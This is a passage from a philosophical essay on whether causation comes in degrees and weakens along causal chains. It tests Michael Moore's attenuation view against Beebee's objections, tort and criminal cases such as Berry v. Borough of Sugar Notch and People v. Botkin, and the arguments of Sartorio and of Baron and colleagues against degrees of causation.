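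Alexander and Ferzan's criticism would apply even if the weakening could be measured perfectly. Demirtas cites them among those who argue that degrees of causation have unacceptable moral consequences. An example for attenuation might be two suppliers who each hand a loaded gun to a different killer. One killer walks next door and shoots someone, while the other takes a taxi, a train and a ferry first. Even if the longer journey makes the second supplier less of a cause, it is hard to believe that this supplier deserves a lighter sentence.

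Demirtas points out that the general objection assumes blame is proportional to causal contribution. One can reject that assumption and keep degrees of causation. This seems right, so the case of the two suppliers doesn't refute the claim that causation weakens. Moore can't use this answer as freely, because he wants degrees of causation to help explain why accomplices are often less responsible than principals.

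### An hour on a streetcar and 170 years in New Zealand

Moore's case for attenuation depends on common sense about examples like Caesar's, but Beebee thinks common sense does not support him in general. People talk about the present-day effects of the British colonisation of Australia, the Industrial Revolution and the Second World War, and she has never heard anyone object that too many events have happened since. Her objection applies however the events are counted, because if common sense doesn't treat causation as weakening, no measure of weakening can match it.

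Moore could reply that these events are still causes, only weak ones, or that they began with great strength. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the appeal to common sense with less support, because the theory now fits equally well with judging one remote event a minor cause and another a major one.

Beebee's legal examples pose a greater problem for the idea that the weakening can be measured. In the late 1980s the United States government paid reparations to Japanese Americans and Japanese residents whom it had interned during the Second World War, and in some cases to their descendants. Beebee takes this as legal recognition of a causal connection lasting some forty years. In New Zealand, under a 1975 Act, a tribunal investigates claims by Māori that government policies or practices inconsistent with the Treaty of Waitangi have harmed them. The Act covers policies and practices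 from any time since the treaty took effect in 1840, about 170 years before Beebee was writing.

In the streetcar case, by contrast, the speeding happened perhaps an hour before the injury. Beebee concludes that no measure could have causal influence last for 170 years in one case and run out within an hour in the other. Any measure would therefore overturn a good deal of existing law.

The internment example is weaker than it looks. Internment harmed people as soon as the government imprisoned them, and paying them forty years later didn't lengthen the chain between the wrong and the harm. The descendants are a better example if the payments were for harm that they suffered themselves. The land claims are better still, since the taking of a family's land in the nineteenth century could well leave its members poorer today. (Someone might reply that a government which still holds the land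 is doing a new wrong every year, in which case the relevant cause is recent.)

Moore counts events and allows for initial strength, so the contrast between 170 years and an hour doesn't refute him directly. But some arithmetic suggests that Beebee is right about any steady loss per event. Suppose the speeding passes through 20 events and the taking of land through 1,000, and compare two rates of loss:

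| Loss at each event | Strength left after 20 events | Strength left after 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 12 per cent | Practically none |
| A thousandth | 98 per cent | 37 per cent |

At the faster rate, the taking of the land would have to start out more than 10⁴⁴ times as strong a cause as the speeding for the two to end up equally strong. At the slower rate, the land claim still holds, but so does the claim against the driver. Moore could describe the history of the land in far fewer events: the government takes the land, the family farms elsewhere, and the children inherit less. But if he can choose whichever description gives the verdict he wants, the number of events is not evidence for that verdict.

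Dilution can differ between the two cases. A falling tree is a large independent contributor, and it enters the streetcar chain just before the injury. A family's loss of its land might pass from one generation to the next with much less contribution from other causes. So Beebee's claim that no measure could fit both cases is too strong. It holds for measures on which causation weakens steadily with time or with the number of events, but not for measures that depend on what else joins the chain.

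### Energy and blood

If counting events fails, a cause's degree might instead be measured by how much energy it transfers. Demirtas suggests this measure for someone who thinks causes work by transferring energy, and he finds a similar suggestion in Moore's 2012 reply. In his example, three people carry a heavy table into a kitchen. Two of them hold one corner each, and the third, who is very strong, holds the other two. The strong person seems to have contributed more, and she also transferred more energy to the table.

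The energy measure works here because the effect is the movement of a heavy object, which takes energy. It works less well for a death. Beebee points out that a very hard punch transfers more energy to a victim than a gentle stab with a very sharp knife, but the punch is not more of a cause of death for that reason. Loss of blood doesn't work as a general measure either, because a punch can kill without drawing blood. Moore's example of the two blows avoids this problem only because both defendants contributed to the death by making the victim bleed.

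If we measure influence by the energy at each stage of a chain, the influence of a dropped match grows as the forest burns. Moore's encyclopedia entry mentions a railroad whose sparks burned down an entire town. The flames that reached the last house may have been no weaker than those that reached the first.

We could instead measure only the energy that came from the match. Its share of the total does fall, because the burning wood supplies more and more of the heat. A wooden match gives off roughly a thousand joules of heat and a tonne of dry wood roughly sixteen billion, so by the time a tonne has burned, the match has supplied about one part in sixteen million. This measure gives Moore the decline he wants, but it also implies that an arsonist who deliberately burns down a forest is a negligible cause of the fire and that the trees are the main cause, which no court would accept.

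The same problem arises with other causes that release energy already stored elsewhere, such as a finger on a trigger, a spark or a push to the first domino. People often regard whoever released the energy as the main cause of what followed, but such causes will tend to score very low on measures of energy transferred. This counts against energy transfer, the physical quantity Moore mentions most, as a measure of causation, though it doesn't prove that no physical quantity could measure it.

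### Degree as a basic fact

Moore could still treat the degree of causation as a basic fact that no formula defines, much as Smith did. He says in the encyclopedia entry that defenders of such a view treat causation as something we can "know when we see it".

Demirtas thinks that a theory on which causation is unanalysable could still allow degrees, and he points to Moore's discussions of the idea in his 2012 and 2013 replies. Treating the degree as unanalysable would also avoid an objection from Baron and colleagues, who argue that whatever supposedly determines the degree of causation can explain responsibility directly, so we don't need the degree. If nothing determines the degree, there is nothing to replace it with.

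Beebee imagines a dispute about which of two accomplices was more of a cause of a crime. If degree of causation is basic, people can only consult their intuitions, and when these differ there is no way to tell whose are more reliable. She asks whether the experts would be judges, physicists or philosophers.

This doesn't show that basic degrees don't exist. People could rank things by warmth long before there were thermometers, and they were sometimes wrong, so there were facts about warmth before anyone could measure it. But heat also makes liquids expand, which gave people a way to check their impressions. If degrees of causation show up only in our judgements about causation, we have no way to check those judgements, which is a serious drawback in a theory meant to help courts decide cases.

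If nothing determines the degree of causation, attenuation faces a particular problem. The number of events wouldn't determine the degree either, so we could learn that causation weakens along chains only by judging one chain after another. Those judgements are mixed, since Caesar's influence seems to have faded but the influence of colonisation doesn't.

Wright objects that the intuitions Moore relies on are specifically his own, and that Moore tries to replace all the traditional normative limits on legal responsibility with an analysis based on degrees of causation. These objections are stronger together, because if the degree of causation determines who is liable, and judges can know that degree only by intuition, then a judge who thinks it unfair to hold someone liable may perceive that person as a weaker cause. The Legal Realists thought judges already did something very similar.

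## Limits on liability for remote harm as evidence

Moore's main evidence from the law is that "no area of the law traces causal responsibility indefinitely", as he writes in a passage of the book that Beebee quotes. He infers that lawyers presuppose a causal relation that can weaken to nothing. But courts might stop tracing responsibility for reasons unrelated to how much the defendant caused. The limits on liability support Moore's view only if weakening causation explains them better than those other reasons do.

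### The streetcar and the chestnut tree

Moore's streetcar example appears to come from a Pennsylvania case, *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899). In Beebee's report of the example, the driver speeds early in the journey and a falling tree later injures a passenger. In Justice Fell's account of the case, the injured person was the driver. A violent wind blew down a large chestnut tree as his streetcar passed beneath it, and the tree crushed the roof. He sued the borough for leaving a dangerous tree standing, and the jury found the borough negligent. The borough argued that he had been driving well above its limit of eight miles an hour, and that this speed had brought the car under the tree just as it fell.

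The driver was claiming compensation, so his own liability was not at issue. The court held that his speeding did not bar the claim. Fell wrote that the speed neither caused the accident nor contributed to it. He called it "the merest chance" that the car was under the tree at that moment, since the same thing could have happened to a slow car, and a high speed might have carried the driver past the danger.

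Fell does not mention the number of events between the speeding and the injury. The car was apparently still speeding when the tree hit it, so there may have been very few. His reasoning is closer to a point about likelihood, because speeding did not make a tree more likely to hit the car. Speeding may even have made that less likely, because a car ten metres long takes about 2.8 seconds to pass a given point at eight miles an hour, and half as long at sixteen.

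Fell also considers what would have happened if the tree had fallen before the car arrived. The driver might then have lost the case, because a high speed might have made it impossible to stop in time. But that chain is, if anything, longer: the tree falls, the driver sees it, he brakes, and the car runs into the trunk. A court that counted events would be less willing to blame the speed there, but Fell was more willing.

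Moore could say that courts sometimes respond to features of causation that they don't mention. That may be true, but *Berry* supports him only if the number of events explains the result better than coincidence does. He discusses the case as a coincidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another explanation doesn't involve the length of the chain. Some lawyers would ask whether the speeding, as opposed to the driving, was necessary for the impact. Arguably it was not, since the tree would have missed the car at any other speed, above or below the limit.

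### Poisoned candy and a buried bomb

The court in *People v. Botkin*, a case lawyers cite against measuring remoteness by distance, did not decide whether distance weakens causation. The defendant posted a box of poisoned candy from San Francisco to Elizabeth Dunning in Dover, Delaware, who ate some and died (Garoutte 1901). Moore's encyclopedia entry puts the victim in New Jersey. The defendant's lawyers relied on the distance only to argue that California could not try her. The court held that it could, because she had committed part of the murder there. It reversed her conviction anyway because of faulty jury instructions, but a second trial also ended in a conviction (Widener Law Library, *The Dover poisoned candy murders*).

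Both sides took it for granted that sending the candy could be murder. This is a problem for Moore's idea that causation weakens with the number of events, as well as for the idea that it weakens with distance. Postal workers had to collect the box, sort it, load it on to trains and deliver it, and Dunning had to open it and eat the candy. If the chain in the streetcar case is too long for legal responsibility, this one should be too. Moore could reply that poisoning candy is a stronger cause to begin with, but he would need a reason other than the verdict.

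Moore can explain the buried bomb case more easily, because so little happens to the bomb underground. But his rivals can also explain it easily. Anyone who buries a live bomb can foresee that it may injure someone, an explosion is exactly the danger that makes burying it wrong, and nobody else needs to do anything for it to go off.

### Limits that courts adopt as policy

Some legal limits have little to do with how much anyone caused. At common law, an attacker was not guilty of homicide if the victim survived for more than a year and a day. A wound that kills after 370 days may do so in the same way as one that kills after 360, so a gradual weakening of causation could not explain a sudden cut-off between them.

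The first-house rule is another example. As Moore describes it, a railroad whose sparks burned an entire town had to pay only for the house or houses that the sparks ignited directly. He traces the rule to an 1866 decision of New York's highest court, *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.* According to Hunt, a careless crew or a defective engine set fire to the railroad's own woodshed in Syracuse. Heat and sparks from the shed soon ignited Ryan's house, 130 feet away, and the fire destroyed it. The railroad did not have to pay for the house, so the court allowed even less recovery than the rule's name suggests.

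In 1899, in *Hoffman v. King*, the same court explained the decision by saying that the damage was too remote and was not the natural and expected result of the fire. But it doesn't take many events for heat to cross 130 feet, and a burning woodshed is an obvious danger to the house next door. Hunt also gave a more practical reason, that people in a commercial community run the risk of their neighbours' conduct and can insure against it. Moore mentions another in his encyclopedia entry, that the rule protected a young railroad industry from ruinous claims.

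*Ryan* shows that a court can call a harm "remote" when its reasons are mainly economic. Within six years, the court had narrowed the decision. In *Webb v. R., W. & O.R.R. Co* (1872), Folger thought it hardly new to hold people liable when a fire they negligently start on their own land spreads to the land next door. Since fires presumably spread the same way in 1872 as in 1866, the change was in the law rather than in the causation.

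Moore objects to policy tests because he thinks liability must depend on real causation to be just. Even if he is right, courts may still use such tests. Moore uses their decisions as evidence about causation, but a decision made to protect railroads is poor evidence about causation, whether or not it was just. Knobe and Shapiro (2021) note in *Proximate Cause Explained* that the Legal Realists William Prosser and W. Page Keeton thought "responsible cause" would be a better name for proximate cause.

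A more recent British case shows that judgements of fault can affect findings of causation even when the chain is very short. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, describes *Hughes*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court decision about an uninsured man who was driving safely when a car on the wrong side of the road hit him head-on. The other driver died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing death by driving while uninsured, an offence that did not require proof of fault. The court held that a driver causes a death in this sense only if he was at least partly at fault in controlling the car. Simester thinks the court was mistaken, because there is a physical kind of causation that doesn't depend on fault. He seems right about causation, but Moore's argument, unlike Simester's, relies on courts' findings being good evidence about it.

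### Foreseeability

Another explanation is that courts limit liability to harms the defendant could have foreseen. Lawyers usually defend this test by saying that holding people liable for harms they could not foresee is unfair or would not deter anyone.

A court that used this test would seem to treat causation as weakening even if it did not weaken. Suppose each event in a chain has a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before. The chance that the first event leads to the tenth event after it is then about 35 per cent. A cause that lost a tenth of its remaining strength at each of ten events would also end up with about 35 per cent of its original strength. Under either explanation, then, courts would generally become more reluctant to impose liability as chains get longer. To tell the explanations apart, we would need long chains in which every step was predictable, or short ones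 that nobody could have predicted. The candy case is roughly a long, predictable chain and the falling tree case a short, unpredictable one, and foreseeability fits the results better in both.

Moore objects that the foreseeability test is redundant. Suppose a driver is negligent because he could foresee hitting a pedestrian. If he then hits one, asking whether he could have foreseen it adds nothing. The question is useful only when the harm differs in kind from the one that made the conduct wrong, and Moore thinks another test deals with those cases better.

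But some courts ask only whether the defendant could have foreseen the intervening event. A finding of negligence doesn't settle this question, because a jury can find someone negligent for lighting a fire on a dry day without deciding whether an exceptional gale was foreseeable.

### Harm within the risk

Moore thinks a test called harm within the risk does this job better. Under this test, a defendant is liable only for the kind of harm whose risk made the act wrong. For example, dropping a can of nitroglycerin is negligent because it might explode. If the can instead cuts someone's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death falls outside the risk. The test would also explain *Berry* without assuming that causation weakens, since speed limits presumably exist to prevent collisions, not to keep streetcars away from falling trees.

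Hurd and Moore (2002) attack this test in *Negligence in the Air*. They argue that any harm fits many descriptions, so whether it was of the "same kind" as the risk depends on which description a court picks. They also argue that the test lets blameworthy people avoid paying for harm they caused. They also object that the test compares the kind of harm risked with the harm that happened and ignores the chain of events that led to it. If someone risked a death and a death occurred, the test gives the same result whether two events or two thousand came between the act and the death. A court that used only this test would have no rule against liability for remote harm.

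The torts scholar Warren Seavey, who defended the test, accepted that neither a long time nor a long series of events between the negligence and the harm prevents liability. If Seavey is right about the law, Moore has much less evidence than he supposes, because cases that seem to deny liability for remoteness must deny it for some other reason.

Hurd and Moore reply by quoting Justice Cardozo, who wrote that "there is no use in arguing that distance ought not to count" if experience shows that it does. But Cardozo (1918), in *Bird v. St. Paul Fire & Marine Insurance*, was deciding whether a canal boat's insurance policy covered some damage. An insurer and a boat owner might well agree that "fires" means fires fairly close to the boat. Their agreement would show what they meant by the policy, not that a distant fire is less of a cause.

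Their other reply is that causal relations plausibly peter out as they pass through events, so the law is right to limit remote liability. This may be a good defence of the limits for someone who already believes in attenuation. It can't also be part of an argument from the limits to attenuation, because it assumes what that argument is meant to show. (Hurd and Moore add that an act's contribution shrinks as larger and larger groups of other events join it. This is dilution, not a loss at each link.)

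Zipursky (2009) gives the test a different foundation. He argues that the version in the American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, makes most sense if negligence is relational. On a relational view, people are careless towards particular people or about particular harms, rather than careless in general. A court that refuses compensation for a harm outside the risk is then deciding whether the defendant wronged the victim through that kind of carelessness, which it can do without judging how much the defendant caused.

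Hurd and Moore have a stronger argument from the rule that defendants must take their victims as they find them. In *Koehler v. Waukesha Milk Co.*, a milk vendor negligently left a chipped bottle on a woman's doorstep. She cut her hand and, because of a rare blood condition, developed blood poisoning and died. The vendor was liable for the death as well as the cut, although hardly anyone would have foreseen a death and the risk of death is not what makes delivering a chipped bottle careless.

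Counting events explains this result well, because only a few events come between the cut and the death. Dilution explains it poorly, because it implies that the vendor's share of the death was small, given that the blood condition contributed a great deal and did not depend on the vendor. But dilution better explains why a man who lit a fuse is not responsible when lightning relights it. No single version of Moore's view seems to explain both results.

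### Voluntary acts and coincidences

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that the law takes its idea of causation from everyday life. Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they start from something like the but-for test, leaving aside cases where two factors would each have been enough to produce the harm. They then count two kinds of necessary condition as causes, voluntary human acts that are free and informed, and coincidences, meaning abnormal conjunctions of events. They treat all other necessary conditions as background. On their view, a voluntary act or coincidence causes a later harm only if no other voluntary act or coincidence comes between them.

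On this theory the length of a chain doesn't matter. Suppose a railroad negligently derails a tank car and petrol runs through the streets of a town. If someone then deliberately sets light to the petrol, that act breaks the chain from the railroad to the fire, however short the chain is. Botkin's chain remains unbroken across the continent, because neither the postal workers nor Dunning knew about the poison. The falling tree in *Berry* breaks the chain because it was a coincidence.

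Moore thinks this theory is incomplete, because causation in the law weakens gradually as well as ending suddenly. Hurd and Moore also find it puzzling that whether a later act breaks the chain can depend on what the later actor intended, since a lit match burns petrol the same way whether someone threw it or dropped it.

Simester accepts some of this, agreeing with Moore that physical causation can peter out. He compares it to a ping-pong ball dropped into a turbulent stream. The person who drops it influences where it goes at first, but doesn't control which of two channels it enters further down. This example may show only that people lose the ability to predict or control the result, not that causation peters out. In a chaotic system, a tiny change at the start can make a large difference later, so the ball's channel may well depend on exactly where it was dropped.

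But Simester argues that causation in law includes more than physical chains. In a New Zealand case, a man assaulted a woman and left her unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, where the incoming tide drowned her. The court held that he had caused her death. No continuous physical process ran from the blow to the drowning, so Simester thinks we need a second, indirect kind of causation, along with rules about which later events prevent it. The court would probably have ruled differently if he had left her above the high-water mark and a freak wave had drowned her.

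On this view, rules about intervening acts need not describe a real break in the causal chain. They are partly moral, and they differ between areas of law. Suppose a man beats someone and leaves him helpless in a dangerous district, where a member of a rival gang shoots him dead. In criminal law, the first attacker has not killed the victim, even if he foresaw the shooting. In tort law, Simester writes, he would typically be liable for the death. An English court similarly held a decorator liable for a burglary that happened after he went out and left a customer's front door unlocked. The number of events between the beating and the shooting is the same in both areas of law, so Moore would have to explain the difference by saying that they require different amounts of causation.

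The table compares what these explanations imply with what courts decided.

| Case | Decision | Counting events | Foreseeability | Harm within the risk | Hart and Honoré |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding streetcar | Speed not a cause | Speed counts | Speed doesn't count | Speed doesn't count | Speed doesn't count |
| Poisoned candy | Sender can be guilty of murder | Doubtful | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
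| Chipped bottle | Vendor liable for death | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Ryan's house | Railroad not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Counting events explains the chipped bottle but does not easily explain the other cases, unless the candy was an unusually strong cause to begin with. Hart and Honoré's theory fits every case except *Ryan*, where the court had economic reasons for its decision. Four cases are too few to establish a theory, and Moore could choose others. I left policy out of the table because a court could have a policy reason for any of these decisions or for the opposite one. Policy is therefore a weak explanation unless the judges state their reasons, as Hunt did in *Ryan*.

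### Harm that someone intended

Lawyers have a maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. This is hard to explain if limits on liability reflect only how much causation is left. Suppose a murderer and a confectioner each send a box of poisoned candy from San Francisco to Dover. The murderer added the poison deliberately, while the confectioner carelessly let it in. The same events follow in each case, so causation should weaken equally in both. Under the maxim, remoteness could still protect the confectioner but not the murderer.

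The maxim does not make people responsible for every harm they wanted. In an example Hurd and Moore discuss, someone poisons the water of a traveller who is setting out into the desert, and another person, also hoping to kill the traveller, drains the water. The traveller dies of thirst. The poisoner intended the traveller's death, but the poison did nothing to cause it.

Foreseeability and harm within the risk both explain the maxim. Moore himself says, when he calls the foreseeability test redundant, that any harm a person intends is foreseeable. An intended harm is also the kind of harm that made the act wrong. Someone who held either view would therefore expect courts to disregard distance when the defendant intended the harm.

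Moore's encyclopedia entry lists the maxim among the facts about legal causation, but his reference to intention's "supposed aphrodisiac powers" suggests that he doubts it. He could keep it by separating the amount of causation from the amount the law requires. The murderer and the confectioner would be causes to the same slight degree, but a court might require less causation from someone who intended to kill. This view is coherent and fits the idea that responsibility depends on both causation and fault. But then the point at which courts stop imposing liability depends partly on the defendant's state of mind, so we can't infer from that point alone how far causation has weakened.

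Even without intention, a defendant in most tort cases is either fully liable or not liable at all. If causation faded gradually and liability followed it, we might expect a defendant to owe less as the harm became more remote. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that the law should change so that defendants are liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

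## The general dispute over degrees of causation

Kaiserman's proposal and Moore's account both require that some causes contribute more than others to an effect. Philosophers debating whether this is possible have mostly used examples in which the causes are equally distant from the effect, such as two people shooting the same victim at once.

### Three arguments for degrees

Baron and colleagues divide the arguments for degrees of causation into three kinds. The entailment argument is that causation has degrees if a correct theory of causation implies that it does. On David Lewis's later theory, for example, one event causes another if changes in whether, when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens, directly or through a series of such influences. A harder throw would break a vase into more pieces, and a later throw would break it later. An event can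 have more or less influence of this kind, so it can be more or less of a cause.

This argument relies on Lewis's theory, which Goh (2020) argues gets the degrees wrong in *Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's "Causation as Influence", and Degrees of Causation*. Bruno fires a ball straight at a jar, and Sylvie fires an identical ball that would have bounced twice on the way. The balls collide in mid-air and swap paths, so Sylvie's ball breaks the jar. If Sylvie had fired a moment later, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have broken the jar in the same way, whereas a change in Bruno's timing would have changed how the jar broke. On Lewis's theory, Sylvie's shot is therefore much less of a cause than Bruno's, but Goh thinks it is at least as much of one.

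According to the intuition argument, causation has degrees because it seems to. In experiments, people asked how far they agree that one event caused another often choose the middle of the scale. Baron and colleagues suggest that these people may only be reporting how sure they are. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026), reply that people in one of the same studies were sometimes completely sure that something was a weak cause, which seems to answer this objection. But the argument also assumes that causation is as people ordinarily take it to be, and experiments on their judgements can't establish that.

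Baron and colleagues concentrate on the practice argument: some practice is reasonable, it would be reasonable only if causation came in degrees, and so causation does come in degrees. We blame some people more than others for the same outcome, courts make some defendants pay more than others, and scientists ask how much each of several factors polluted a river. Baron and colleagues agree that these practices are reasonable but deny that this requires causation to come in degrees. In one of their examples, two cars collide when one driver is texting and the other is watching the road. The texting driver is more to blame because that driver was careless, whether or not one driver contributed more to the collision.

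Demirtas argues against denying degrees of causation because so many beliefs and decisions seem to involve them. A student may respect her maths teacher more than her other teachers because she thinks that teacher did the most to help her graduate with honours. A historian may think nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism. If bad roads are more of a cause of accidents than bad driving, it makes sense to spend money on roads first. Demirtas accepts that some of these judgements may have other explanations, but would be surprised if all of them did. Even then, the explanations would probably be of several different kinds, whereas degrees of causation explain all the judgements at once.

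Denying degrees of causation may be less of a problem than these examples suggest. The claim about roads concerns accidents in general, and Baron and colleagues find degrees plausible for general claims. Demirtas also doesn't defend a particular measure of degrees. Without one that fits both the student's and the historian's judgements, it is hard to tell whether those judgements have a single explanation.

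### Four shootings

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that degrees of causation are an illusion. Her argument uses four cases.

| Case | What happens | Is your shot enough to kill? | Does the death depend on your shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | You alone shoot the victim, who dies | Yes | Yes |
| Bullet-with-Bird | A bird slows your bullet and dislodges a boulder; bullet and boulder together kill the victim, though neither could alone | No | Yes |
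| Difference | You alone shoot the victim, who dies | Yes | Yes |
| No Difference | Many people shoot at once, and any one of the bullets would have killed the victim | Yes | No |

You seem to contribute less to the death in Bullet-with-Bird than in Bullet, which suggests that a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being sufficient for the effect. You also seem to contribute less in No Difference than in Difference, which suggests that a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being necessary for the effect.

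The two criteria give opposite results when we compare Bullet-with-Bird with No Difference. You contribute more in No Difference if we measure contribution by closeness to sufficiency, but more in Bullet-with-Bird if we measure it by closeness to necessity. Sartorio has no clear intuition about which answer is right and sees no principled way to choose between them.

The same conflict can arise within a single case. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, imagines cooking a dish with black beans and cilantro. The beans are a main ingredient but could be replaced by other beans, while the cilantro is a small ingredient that no other herb could replace. The beans contribute more if we measure by closeness to sufficiency, and the cilantro contributes more if we measure by closeness to necessity. Sartorio concludes that it makes no sense to ask which contributes more overall. On this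 view, each is a cause because it joined with other causes to produce the dish, and that contribution has no degrees.

She still has to explain why some causes seem to contribute more than others, and *Does causation come in degrees?* (Chen 2025) describes her explanations. In Bullet-with-Bird, surprise misleads us, because nobody expects the bird. If a killer chose a weak bullet because the victim was a small child, the bullet would be enough only because of the child's frailty, but we wouldn't think the killer contributed less. If it takes a strong bullet and a weak one to kill someone, the strong one seems to do more, but it only has the power to kill in more situations. In Difference, your shot was both sufficient and necessary, so there are two reasons to call it a cause, and we mistake the extra reason for extra causation.

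In a 2023 reply that Chen discusses, Joshua Goh gives counterexamples to all of these explanations. Suppose two killers agree to fire together at someone who will die only if both bullets hit. Nothing surprising happens, but each killer seems to contribute less than a lone killer would. Or suppose a missile launch needs the support of two advisers, one who can persuade the president on any subject and one who can do so only on domestic policy. If both support the launch, the adviser with more power to persuade doesn't seem to be more of a cause of it.

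In Goh's other counterexample, two students each pass an exam by looking at a textbook. One would otherwise have failed, but the other would have passed anyway, because the student's father had bribed the examiner. Goh thinks looking at the book is no more a cause of passing for the first student than for the second. If so, an extra reason for calling something a cause doesn't make it seem more of a cause. But then being necessary for the outcome doesn't either, which casts doubt on one of the two criteria in Sartorio's argument.

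Demirtas objects to the inference that degrees of causation are an illusion because the criteria for them conflict. Utilitarians and Kantians sometimes disagree about whether an act is right, but hardly anyone concludes that moral rightness is an illusion. Theories of causation itself also conflict. When either of two bullets would have been enough to kill, neither is a cause according to the but-for test, and both are causes according to a theory based on energy transfer, yet nobody infers that causation is unreal. Demirtas is right that conflict alone proves little, but the comparison with ethics is imperfect. Utilitarians and Kantians each think the other side has the wrong criterion, whereas both of Sartorio's criteria look plausible and nothing seems to favour one over the other.

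One can accept all this and still believe that causation comes in degrees. Goh's reply defends the view that some causal contributions are incommensurable, meaning that neither is greater and they aren't equal. On this view, you contribute more in Bullet than in Bullet-with-Bird or No Difference, because your shot in Bullet ranks higher by one criterion and no lower by the other. Only your contributions in Bullet-with-Bird and No Difference are incommensurable with each other.

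Sartorio's interest in the question comes from the ethics of war, where some philosophers argue that civilians aren't liable to attack because they contribute too little to an unjust war. Chen's example shows why incommensurable contributions raise a problem for this argument. A soldier shoots someone whom another soldier would have shot anyway, while a civilian engineer is the only person who can maintain the army's electronic systems. The soldier contributes more if contribution is measured by closeness to sufficiency, and the engineer contributes more if it is measured by closeness to necessity. If neither contributes more overall, their contributions can't explain why only the soldier is a legitimate target. This is a problem for that theory of civilian immunity, but it doesn't show that causal contributions never differ in degree.

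### The polluted lake

Baron and colleagues accept that closeness to necessity, closeness to sufficiency and other such quantities have degrees. They deny that we need to treat any of them as degrees of causation. They take their main example from Sartorio. Three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid stays in the water, all of Y's evaporates, and all but a drop of Z's evaporates. X seems more culpable for the pollution than Z, and there are two ways to explain this:

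- X was more of a cause of the pollution than Z.
- X was a cause of more of the pollution than Z.

The first explanation uses degrees of causation. The second treats causation as all-or-nothing and uses amounts of pollution, which we can measure in litres. Baron and colleagues claim only that the second is at least as good as the first. That is enough to answer the practice argument, because blaming X more would be reasonable even if causation had no degrees.

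The strategy is harder to apply to a death, since nobody causes more of a death than someone else. Baron and colleagues suggest using whatever makes one person seem more of a cause, such as planning more of it or hitting the victim harder. In another of their examples, a company goes bankrupt after one director's mild negligence costs it a million dollars and another's gross negligence costs it a hundred thousand. If the grossly negligent director seems more liable, the degree of negligence explains why. Degrees of causation would be no better an explanation, since the mildly negligent director lost the company far more money.

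The strategy called "cutting out the middleman" explains differences in responsibility without appealing to degrees of causation. For example, if X was supposedly more of a cause than Y because X's act was closer to being necessary, that closeness can explain directly why X is more responsible.

One could use the same strategy against causation as a whole. If causation is a matter of what would have happened otherwise, we could talk about that instead of causes. Baron and colleagues accept this, and concede that being able to do without something is not a reason to deny that it exists. They therefore need a further argument for giving up degrees of causation.

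### Three authors and one ranking

Baron and colleagues also argue that no single measure could serve every purpose for which people want degrees of causation. Imagine that three people write a paper. A had the idea but did little else, B spent the most hours on replaceable work such as checking references, and C wrote most of the words. A comes closest to being necessary for the paper, and B perhaps comes closest to being sufficient. The others may owe A the most gratitude, because without the idea there would have been no paper. They may also think that A should do any rewriting, having done so little so far. If someone asks who contributed more, Baron and colleagues want to know whether that means more time, effort or brain power, and "more causing" would not be a helpful answer.

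Someone could respond that each measure has its own kind of degree of causation. Baron and colleagues reply that if there is only one kind of causation, it is unclear why these different quantities should all count as degrees of it. If each quantity instead has its own kind of causation, there are many more kinds than philosophers usually accept.

Another response is to combine the measures into an overall ranking, as people do when they judge that one person is healthier than another. Baron and colleagues object that an economic result, Arrow's impossibility theorem, rules this out. Kenneth Arrow proved it about combining voters' preferences, but it also applies to combining other rankings. Suppose the three authors rank as follows (the rankings are invented for illustration):

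| Contribution | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A | B | C |
| Hours | B | C | A |
| Words | C | A | B |

A natural rule is that whoever ranks higher in most respects contributed more overall. By this rule, A ranks above B because of ideas and words, B above C because of ideas and hours, and C above A because of hours and words. These rankings form a circle, so the rule gives no overall ranking.

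Arrow's theorem shows that no other rule avoids such trouble without a cost. Baron and colleagues want a rule to meet four conditions:

1. It works for any combination of rankings.
2. If X ranks above Y in every respect, X ranks above Y overall.
3. The overall order of X and Y depends only on how those two compare in each respect, and not on any third cause.
4. No single respect always decides the overall ranking.

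When there are three or more causes to rank, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all four conditions and always produce a complete overall ranking. Baron and colleagues conclude that nothing can serve as an overall degree of causation.

That limit to rankings matters because, if we know how many hours each author worked and how many words each wrote, we can weight the two and add them up, as a teacher combines marks from different exams. This meets all four conditions, but it requires an exchange rate, such as one hour for every two hundred words, and it is hard to see what could make one rate correct. So the theorem adds less than it seems to, because the underlying problem is still that the different contributions have no common scale. This is also why Goh calls some of them incommensurable.

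Baron and colleagues accept that we could avoid the problem by leaving some causes unranked, but they object that responsibility requires a complete ranking, because we need to know who deserves the greater punishment. Illari and colleagues agree that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility, but think degrees of causation have other uses that don't require a unique ranking.

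Their main example is medicine. A person with diabetes may have low blood sugar one morning because of the disease, the previous day's exercise, an insulin dose and breakfast. To prevent another episode, the person needs to know which of these mattered most. Researchers can measure how much the exercise raised the probability of an episode, how much it hastened the episode, and how much it worsened it. These measures may rank the causes differently, but each helps someone who wants to prevent an episode, delay it or make it milder. Similarly, nutrition researchers use different scores for the quality of a diet and still agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease.

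Illari and colleagues show that degrees can be useful without being unique. Baron and colleagues could accept all of these measures but call them measures of probability, timing and severity. It makes no difference to someone managing diabetes whether the measures are also degrees of causation, and Illari and colleagues say they aren't taking a metaphysical position. The question matters more to Moore, who wants the law to draw a line on a single scale of real causal contribution.

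### Ten teenagers and a boulder

Demirtas illustrates the objection that degrees of causation have unacceptable moral consequences with a case in which ten teenagers push a boulder down a hill, saving a climber trapped under it. One is slightly stronger than the others, but they all push as hard as they can, and the boulder wouldn't have moved if any one of them hadn't pushed. If causation has degrees, the strongest seems to be more of a cause of the rescue and so to deserve more praise. But it seems wrong to praise one of them more for being stronger when they all did everything they could.

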